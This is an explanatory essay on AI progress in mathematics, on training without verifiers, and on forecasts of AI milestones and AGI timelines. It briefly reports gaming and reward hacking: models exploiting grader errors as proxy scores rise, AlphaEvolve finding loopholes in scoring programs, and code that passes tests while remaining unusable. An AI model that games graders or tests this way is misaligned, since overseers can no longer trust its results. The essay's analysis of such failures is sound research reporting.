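Huan and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, in two ways using only mathematics. The version trained to imitate written solutions got worse at many general tasks, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over much better. Measurements inside the models suggested that imitation had disturbed more of the base model's existing knowledge. This is good evidence that the training method affects transfer, but weaker evidence about open-ended judgement, because many of the other tasks also had definite answers.

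Evidence from everyday reasoning is mixed too. The jump from GPT-4o to o1-preview on SimpleBench suggests that learning to reason at length can help with common sense. But extended thinking added little on BrainBench and typically nothing on the test of counting items in a list.

Progress in one area can come with losses in another. In thezvi's *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He also thinks AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing. These are one experienced user's impressions, and something other than mathematical training could have caused the losses.

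In a July 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Daniel Litt listed several obstacles to AI doing high-quality mathematical research on its own. They included difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards, and a lack of training data. He thought the same obstacles prevented AI from doing many other jobs. Agents have since sustained mathematical projects for days or weeks, so planning and consistency have improved considerably. Clear rewards and training data remain harder to supply where no program can judge the result and people seldom write down what they know.

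### Training without a proof checker

One substitute is a language model that grades answers against a list of criteria. For HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. An answer about sudden chest pain might gain points for advising the patient to call an ambulance and lose points for recommending rest. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used scores from such lists as rewards for reinforcement learning. Their model did better on medical questions than one trained with a grader's single overall mark.

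The criteria are useful because an expert has already decided what matters. For the car wash question, someone would have to write that the car needs to be at the car wash, which the model overlooked. A model can learn many such lessons from lists of criteria, but it's unclear how well it would apply them to a situation the experts hadn't considered.

A grader also makes mistakes, and training encourages a model to exploit them. If the grader accepts more bad answers than good ones, training will mostly reinforce the bad ones.

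Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large grader to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller graders to imitate it. When they optimised a language model for a small grader's score, that score kept rising, but the large grader's score rose at first and then fell. Larger imitators with more training data delayed the decline, so better graders should help, but Lean's kernel doesn't have this problem.

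Software has something closer to a proof checker, because programmers write automatic tests. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its solutions passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use. They lacked documentation, had poor code or included too few tests. Current models are far better at programming, but tests still check only part of what a programmer wants.

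Many engineering problems have a numerical score instead of a simple pass or fail. According to Dong-A Ilbo, AlphaEvolve proposes programs, keeps the top-scoring 10%, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. On 67 mathematical problems, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and improved on some. The same method also worked in Google's data centres, where the company says a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of its computing resources. Tao, who worked on the mathematical study, warned that AlphaEvolve was also good at finding loopholes in scoring programs, such as too much tolerance for approximate answers.

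For physical tasks, a simulator can provide the consequences. In 2025 Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving system on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic without human driving data. In simulation, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. This is strong evidence for Sutton's view that a system can learn from its own experience. But the simulator gave the system the position of every nearby car, which a real car has to work out from its sensors.

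A simulator's errors matter once a system trained in it is used in the real world. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in simulation, varying details such as friction and the size of the cube so that the hand would cope with a real one. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts on cubes that needed 15 turns, and about 20% on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. When it failed, it was usually because it dropped the cube.

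## How well were these advances forecast?

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. The prediction about the theorem came true in 1996, when a computer proved the Robbins conjecture, if that result counts as important. In recent years most of the well-known forecasts about AI and mathematics have been too pessimistic, while forecasts about robots and self-driving cars have often remained too optimistic.

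### Contest problems

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. Google released that result on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if Google had waited until July. But they hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025.

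The contest's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made the miss look worse. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

Some results were lower than forecast. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, scores rose somewhat more slowly than the forecasters predicted. Steinhardt's forecast of the June 2023 MATH score, which he made just after the big miss, was also slightly too high. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the actual result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution.

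The best-known bet on the Olympiad came from an exchange in November 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They borrowed the terms from a challenge that also required the AI to be open-source, but Yudkowsky's estimate didn't depend on that. After AI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

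Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. None did, though AlphaProof came close in 2024 by solving Problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Under Christiano's rule, Problem 3 counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as happened in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve Problem 3. In 2025 the only problem the gold-medal systems missed was the hardest one.

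### Famous open problems

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to. One task was to come up with and prove, routinely and autonomously, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The median answer was 22 years, or about 2045. For solving long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium problem, it was 27 years, or 2050. The forecast for open problems was far too late, unless the AI must work without human guidance. The forecast for publishable theorems is harder to judge, because most of the famous theorems of 2026 answered questions that people had posed.

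The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put a similar question to a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Reynolds reports in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates.

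Mayland's 2% for 2027 will probably turn out to be right, even though AI produced its first solution in 2026. A problem counts as solved on this question only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, after a two-year wait. The wait was seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem with a recognised solution before AI. Forshaw quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that it hasn't decided whether to award the Riemann prize for work done with AI. The forecasts for 2030 could therefore also fail if the institute hasn't recognised a solution by then.

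The same difficulty affects the FRI's best-known figure from 2026. Understanding AI reports that its superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann proof makes that figure look low, but if the question requires Clay's approval, the answer is no and the figure was far too high.

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis kept getting earlier. In November 2025 it was December 2059, as listed beside a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Forecasters gave a 38% chance that it would be. By July 2026 the median date for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement it was 2035, according to Mowshowitz. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to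 date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

The most quoted miss is Terence Tao's remark on 16 October, ten days after OpenAI claimed a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the full hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". The proof came 35 days later. His remark was an off-hand guess with no probability attached, so nobody can score it properly. People much less often quote his excellent forecast from 2025, when he told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that within a few years AI would suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile.

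Daniel Litt lost $200 to Matt Schwartz, who had bet in December 2024 that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The bet was at even odds, so taking Litt's side made sense for anyone who thought the chance was below 50%, and it reveals very little about what Litt believed. A second bet reveals more. In March 2025 Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that builds training tasks for AI, odds of 3 to 1 that AI wouldn't produce papers matching the best few of 2025 by 2030. The papers have to be the AI's own work, at a cost comparable to a human expert's, and Litt is the judge. A bettor should offer such odds only if he puts the AI's chances below 25%. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Litt expected to lose the second bet.

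Some people with a product to promote did better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months later. According to *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, the founders of Harmonic had predicted a Millennium solution by 2028 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2029; both came sooner.

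### Films, kitchens and cars

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if general AI hadn't arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't arrive by then, and Marcus and Ernest Davis chose five tasks as the test. Musk never accepted the bet, which he would have won if AI could do three of the tasks in 2029.

At the end of 2024 Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, some taken from the earlier offer. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair in purely financial terms. The last column interprets the evidence so far and is not a ruling by the judges.

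| Task for the AI | Offered to Musk | Bet with Brundage | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a new film and explain its plot, characters and motives | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| Do the same for a new novel | Yes | Yes | Plausible, but unproven |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Yes | No | Not met |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Yes | Reliability unproven |
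| Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Nearly met |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | No | Yes | Partly met |
| Write biographies without inventing facts | No | Yes | Unproven |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Yes | Unproven |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, or make Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little human help (three tasks) | No | Yes | Not met |

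The proof task is the closest to being met. Claude's version of Fermat's Last Theorem would have seemed impossible in 2022, although "any proof" is a demanding standard in areas where Lean's library has gaps. For video games, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging, but those games are small. The film task is harder to judge, because current models still miss a lot of visual detail and nobody seems to have run the test that Marcus described.

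Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so AI has to complete at least one of the last three. The Navier–Stokes or Riemann proof is arguably a discovery of Nobel calibre. But the Riemann proof probably fails the condition about human help, because Alpöge steered it, and the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science.

Researchers have been too optimistic about household skills. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2016, the median forecast was that a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in under six years, or by about 2022. That year, a research robot at the University of California, Berkeley, impressed robotics researchers by folding a garment in just under two minutes. The 12% success rate on household tasks in Stanford's AI Index suggests that no robot could work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen in 2026 either.

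Forecasts for self-driving cars have a longer record of missed dates. Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, and when it opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still sat in each car to monitor it.

Current forecasts about driving are more cautious. Reynolds reports that autonomous vehicles provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed this share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland argues that AI's capabilities grow quickly but are deployed slowly, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city.

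### The record so far

The table lists the main forecasts by date. Two more Metaculus questions add some balance. *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% in a copy from January 2025, but it didn't require AI to solve the problem. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether AI would do so before July 2025.

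| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Probability or median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer proves an important new theorem | Within ten years | About 28 years late |
| AI researchers | 2016 | A robot folds laundry like a shop employee | About 2022 | Not met by then |
| Musk | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020 |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | August 2021 | Best score on MATH in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
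| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | At least 16% | Happened in 2025 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | The same | 8% | Happened in 2025 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | Did not happen |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI routinely finds and proves publishable theorems | About 2045 | Partly met in 2026 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI solves long-standing problems | About 2050 | Met in 2026, with human guidance |
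| Schwartz, against Litt | December 2024 | Riemann proof by the end of 2026 | Even odds | Schwartz won |
| Metaculus | By January 2025 | Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 58% | Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 |
| Metaculus | Before July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
| FRI experts | 2025 | AI helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | 20.4% | Solutions exist; Clay has not ruled |
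| FRI superforecasters | 2026 | A further Millennium problem by year's end | 10% | Riemann proof in November; no Clay ruling |
| Tao | October 2026 | Riemann proof | "Maybe 2050" | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | Riemann proof | 2035 | November 2026 |

### Why the mathematical forecasts were too late

Many forecasters updated too slowly. Litt admits this about himself in the statement that Marginal Revolution quotes, saying he had misjudged even what existing models could do, let alone future ones. The Metaculus median for Riemann fits this pattern, having moved about 25 years closer in the year before the proof. Forecasters who expect their estimate to keep moving in one direction should move it now. Three readings of one median don't prove that forecasters underreacted, because those who update correctly also shift their estimates after a run of surprising news. But plenty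 of that news was available to anyone following the field.

Forecasters in mid-2021 also extrapolated from models that answered without writing out a chain of thought, the only models with published scores on MATH. Google's 2022 model, Minerva, wrote out its reasoning. It scored 33.6% with a single answer per problem, and 50.3% by producing many answers and choosing the most common one. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the model's training could still have underestimated its score by almost 17 points by assuming that it would answer only once.

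In April 2026, Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". That was a fair description of the public models, but Alpöge was guiding an internal one. Some forecasters saw the importance of such teamwork. In February 2026, traders in a small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave a 20% chance to a proof by people and AI together, 3% to AI alone and 1.7% to people alone. They thought a proof unlikely, but their odds imply about an 81% chance that any proof would be a collaboration. The market's rules also require publication in a prestigious journal, so traders who bet on "no proof" could win even if a proof is found.

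Some forecasters mistakenly assumed that problems hard for people would be equally hard for machines. When he considered the Millennium problems, Mayland tried to allow for Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Researchers in the 2016 survey got the order backwards, expecting robots to fold laundry by about 2022 and AI to do publishable mathematical research only around 2059.

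A problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty, even for people. Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* describes a counterexample to a conjecture from 1844. Litt says mathematicians believed the conjecture mainly because nobody had found a counterexample, rather than because of positive evidence. The counterexample takes only minutes to check once someone explains it. Perhaps few people had looked in the right place. A machine that tries thousands of approaches, regardless of fashion, has an advantage on problems of this kind.

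It's less clear that this explanation applies to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of excellent mathematicians had attacked from many directions. Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann result. Forecasters who thought the problem was exceptionally hard were probably right, but they underestimated how quickly AI systems would become able to solve it.

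### What a miss says about a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. If such a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten independent events, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so one such surprise doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

Christiano calculated how strongly the result of his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky should count as evidence for either of them. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal is evidence of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the evidence in Christiano's favour would have been only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano later agreed that observers shouldn't shift their trust even by a factor of two, since neither man had thought about the question for very long.

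A surprising outcome is stronger evidence of a bad forecast when the forecaster was extremely confident. After the Riemann announcement, someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof in the 40 days left in the year. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". An event with a 1-in-2,000 probability can happen, but a mistake by the forecaster is a far more likely explanation. Mowshowitz reports that Claude then identified its biggest error as ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof had just appeared.

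The misses also aren't independent. Most of the forecasters who predicted too little progress on the Olympiad, the Millennium problems and the Riemann hypothesis underestimated how quickly AI was improving at mathematics, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to many separate ones. But forecasts made in 2021, 2023 and 2025 all erred in the same direction, which is decent evidence of a real bias, at least in mathematics.

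The strength of that evidence depends on how people chose the examples. Many people remember Tao's 2050 forecast, but few mention the 73 Metaculus users who correctly gave AI a 1% chance of solving a Millennium problem before July 2025. Successful forecasts can also be picked out after the fact. In July 2026 a writer called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified the actual proof. In the same story, Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February. With enough people writing about the future, somebody was bound to get the date right.

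A single memorable question can give a misleading picture of who forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts look much better if judged only on whether AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which they gave an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave 2.3%.

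Forecasting platforms also do fairly well over large numbers of questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Platforms that are well calibrated on elections or sport may therefore not be well calibrated on AI.

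A fairer test is to publish a varied set of forecasts in advance and score all of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) did this for games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each category, it gave AI about an 80% chance of completing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing a harder one. If the forecasts are well calibrated, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks. A score of two or eight would suggest poor calibration, though ten tasks are too few for much precision.

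Forecasters can also overcorrect after a shock. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, the odds on real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium problem, the question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the old odds were too low and the new ones are an overreaction.

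## How do capability gaps enter arguments about when general AI will arrive?

When Elon Musk and Yann LeCun disagreed about whether superintelligence had arrived, Musk pointed to the Riemann proof and LeCun pointed to self-driving cars. Both argued from a capability gap, the difference between what AI does well and what it does badly. Whether such a gap should change a forecast depends on what causes it and on what the forecaster means by general AI.

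### A gap as a sign of a missing ingredient

Critics of current methods often argue as follows:

1. AI systems keep failing at something that people find easy.
2. They fail because they lack an ingredient that more scale and training won't supply.
3. Researchers will need a long time to find that ingredient.
4. Therefore general AI is far off.

LeCun thinks the missing ingredient for general AI is a world model, while Marcus thinks it is symbols. In the post that NDTV reprints, LeCun adds that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. François Chollet told The Indian Express in the spring that AI "does not have general intelligence" but has "a lot of different skills". In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that general AI would not arrive before President Trump's second term ends in January 2029.

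Chollet's own puzzles are a good test of this argument. Scale alone had barely helped with them, so the critics' second premise, that something was missing, was true. But OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length, solved most of them by the end of 2024. Researchers had found the missing ingredient within months, so the third premise was false.

A capability gap is better evidence that a problem is hard if it has persisted through many changes of method. Engineers have worked on household robots for decades, first with hand-written rules, then with neural networks, and now with language models, and the robots still fail at most housework. This makes it more likely that housework is hard to automate, but it isn't enough to predict a date.

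The unevenness of AI's abilities has by itself been a poor guide to when general AI will arrive. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian, quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk. He said many people had moved their timelines later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, and his co-authors had just moved their forecast for fully autonomous programming from 2027 to the early 2030s. Within a few months they had reversed most of that change, though AI was still just as uneven.

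### A hard milestone as an early warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons from AI's best results instead of its worst:

1. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign.
2. The methods behind the proof will work for anything that can be definitely tested.
3. AI research can be definitely tested.
4. Therefore AI will soon be very good at improving AI.

Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, but most of the enrichment work is done by 15%. In the remarks that thezvi reprints, Yudkowsky says the concern is that the same process might generalise to something deadly "within the unpredictably immediate future".

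Alexandr Wang of Meta reaches a similar conclusion by ranking fields by difficulty. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, he considers AI research less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that can solve the hypothesis should also be able to do AI research. He says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

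Those obstacles could easily make up most of the work. When Lean checks a proof, the result is final, and a prover can check a thousand lemmas overnight. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method can try it on a small model in a few hours, but a small improvement might be luck, or might vanish in a larger model, and nobody can afford a thousand full-size training runs to find out. The third premise is therefore only partly true, because AI research can be tested, but the tests are slower, noisier and more expensive than checking a proof.

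Understanding AI suggests that faster progress could still follow, because proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models. Even a skill useful only in mathematics and code would be enough to worry Yudkowsky, since much of AI research is mathematics and code.

How much the proof should change someone's views also depends on what they expected beforehand. In December 2024 Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how they would feel if AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, because the news was predictable. Mowshowitz says he felt only "a small lurch" when the news came, because earlier results had already changed his mind.

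### The weakest ability sets the date

A chain of reasoning that people on both sides use, often without stating it, starts from the word "general":

1. General AI needs several different abilities.
2. A system that lacks any one of them isn't general.
3. Some of these abilities will arrive later than others.
4. Therefore general AI will arrive no earlier than the last of them.

In his reply to Musk, LeCun treats a failure at driving as enough to rule out superintelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who expects general AI soon, also accepts that one weakness can disqualify a system. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his proposed test. An AI must pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

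The conclusion follows from the premises, so people can only disagree about which abilities belong on the list and when each will arrive. Suppose the list has four abilities, with these invented probabilities that AI will have each one by 2030:

| Ability | Probability by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% |
| Programming | 90% |
| Understanding images and video | 70% |
| Common sense | 50% |

If the abilities are independent, the probability of having all four is

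0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30.

A forecaster who had given mathematics only 50% would have reached a total of 16% instead of 30%. Strong evidence of progress in mathematics can therefore almost double the forecast, but the 50% for common sense keeps the total low. Once mathematics is at 95%, raising it to 100% would lift the total only from 30% to 31%, while raising common sense from 50% to 95% would lift it to 57%.

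The 30% is also well below the 50% for common sense. General AI can't be more likely than the least likely ability it requires, but it can be much less likely because any of the other abilities could also arrive late.

### What if the abilities arrive together?

The abilities probably aren't independent. More compute or a better training method could improve all of them, and a war or a ban could delay all of them. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it's fast, the four probabilities are 99%, 98%, 90% and 80%. If it's slow, they are 91%, 82%, 50% and 20%. The averages are the same as before, but the chance of having all four abilities is now about 39%, the average of about 70% in the fast case and 7% in the slow case.

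| How the abilities are related | All four by 2030 | Mathematics and programming by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures overlap as little as possible | 5% | 85% |
| Independent | 30% | 86% |
| Fast or slow progress affects all of them | 39% | 86% |
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, AI that has common sense always has the other three abilities, so the outcome depends only on common sense. Correlation greatly changes the forecast for having all four abilities, but it hardly changes the forecast for having both mathematics and programming, since each is likely anyway.

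A mathematical milestone is evidence about common sense only if progress in the two abilities is correlated. Suppose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 had a 30% chance under fast progress and a 5% chance under slow progress. After the proof, fast progress is six times as likely as slow, and the probability of common sense by 2030 rises from 50% to 71%. It would stay at 50% if the abilities were independent, or if the proof were considered equally likely under fast and slow progress.

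People who treat the automated proof as a sign of general AI assume that mathematical ability and everyday reasoning share a cause. The evidence that gains in one carry over to the other is mixed, so the two abilities are probably related in machines, but less closely than in people.

### AI research may not need the weakest ability

The most influential argument for short timelines accepts that common sense may lag:

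1. AI research needs only some abilities, mainly mathematics and programming.
2. AI will soon have those.
3. Faster AI research will then close the remaining gaps.
4. Therefore progress can speed up while AI still lacks common sense, and general AI may follow quickly.

In the invented example, the probability that AI can do both mathematics and programming by 2030 is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, compared with 30% for all four abilities. A forecaster can think that general AI is unlikely by 2030 if progress continues as before, but still expect AI to be able to do AI research well before then.

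The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts these steps separately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a later step, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither definition mentions common sense, so a model could meet either one and still make common-sense errors, such as recommending that someone walk to the car wash to get their car washed.

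However, AI research may require more abilities than those listed. Researchers also have to choose which experiments are worth running, and it is still unclear whether AI can choose important mathematical problems. If this judgement is a third requirement and has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the 86% estimate falls to 43%.

AI can speed up research even if it lacks some of the necessary abilities, but the gaps limit the gain. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at the old speed. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 28% as long, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be only five times as fast until the remaining 20% also sped up.

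It is also uncertain whether faster research would improve every ability. Suppose general AI is ten years away at the old pace. Doubling the pace of research on every ability would cut that to five years, but if only mathematics and programming improved faster, it would still take ten, because common sense would continue at the old pace. Supporters of short timelines need the speed-up to reach the weak abilities too, which is less certain because nobody has a good automatic test of common sense to train on.

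### How much a gap counts under each definition

Some definitions of general AI give common sense a large role and others almost none. Metaculus has a question about the first "weakly general" AI, which it defines by four tests that a single system must pass:

- It has to convince judges in a text conversation that it is human, by the standard of an old contest called the Loebner Prize.
- It needs at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schema test, such as WinoGrande.
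- It has to do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It has to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Language models had passed that mark on WinoGrande by 2021, so by this definition the gap in common sense had almost closed before ChatGPT was released. Most of the remaining difficulty is in the conversation and the video game, though a judge could still test common sense in the conversation by asking about the car wash. In late July 2026, the median forecast was 23 August 2028.

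Metaculus's stricter question, about the "first general AI system", also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, which takes a robot, and to pass a two-hour conversation test in which the judges try to expose it as an AI. The median forecast was October 2032, about four years later than for the weaker question. The robot requirement makes LeCun's complaint about robots central to this question, though it is irrelevant to the weaker one.

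The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general AI, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), excludes physical work but requires much more in other work. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one is enough to fail the definition. Assuming that general AI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' median probability that it will arrive before 2100 was 80%, which suggests a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The institute surveyed both groups in April and May, before the famous proofs.

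*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems instead of predicting when general AI will arrive. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for general AI, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas of human ability, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, because the standard is a well-educated adult, who doesn't prove open conjectures, so the proofs of 2026 would have added nothing to its score. It got no points for storing long-term memories, an ability that forecasters discuss less often than common sense. Everyday knowledge is directly worth only two points, although it also helps with other areas. A system with full marks everywhere except memory would score 90%, which sounds close to general AI, even though it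 couldn't remember a new colleague's name a week later.

| Definition | Role of the gap in common sense | Newest date or score |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Winograd test, which models can pass, and a conversation | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | A longer conversation; also needs a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Can disqualify AI if it affects any non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
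| Hendrycks and colleagues | Two points out of 100 directly | GPT-5: 57% |
| Legg, minimal AGI | One weak point is enough to fail | 65% by 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | Matters only if it slows AI research | Likely in 2027 |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so their definitions of general AI don't explain all of the 22 years between the earliest and latest dates. But quoting one of these dates without its definition leaves out most of what the date means.

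### Has mathematical ability sped up AI research?

One direct example of AI solving a mathematical problem to speed up AI came in 2025, when Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to carry out a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The calculation became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which would save only one day in a 100-day training run.

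Most of the other evidence concerns AI assistance in general, especially with programming. The laboratories' own measures show large gains. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure in several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when an AI writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

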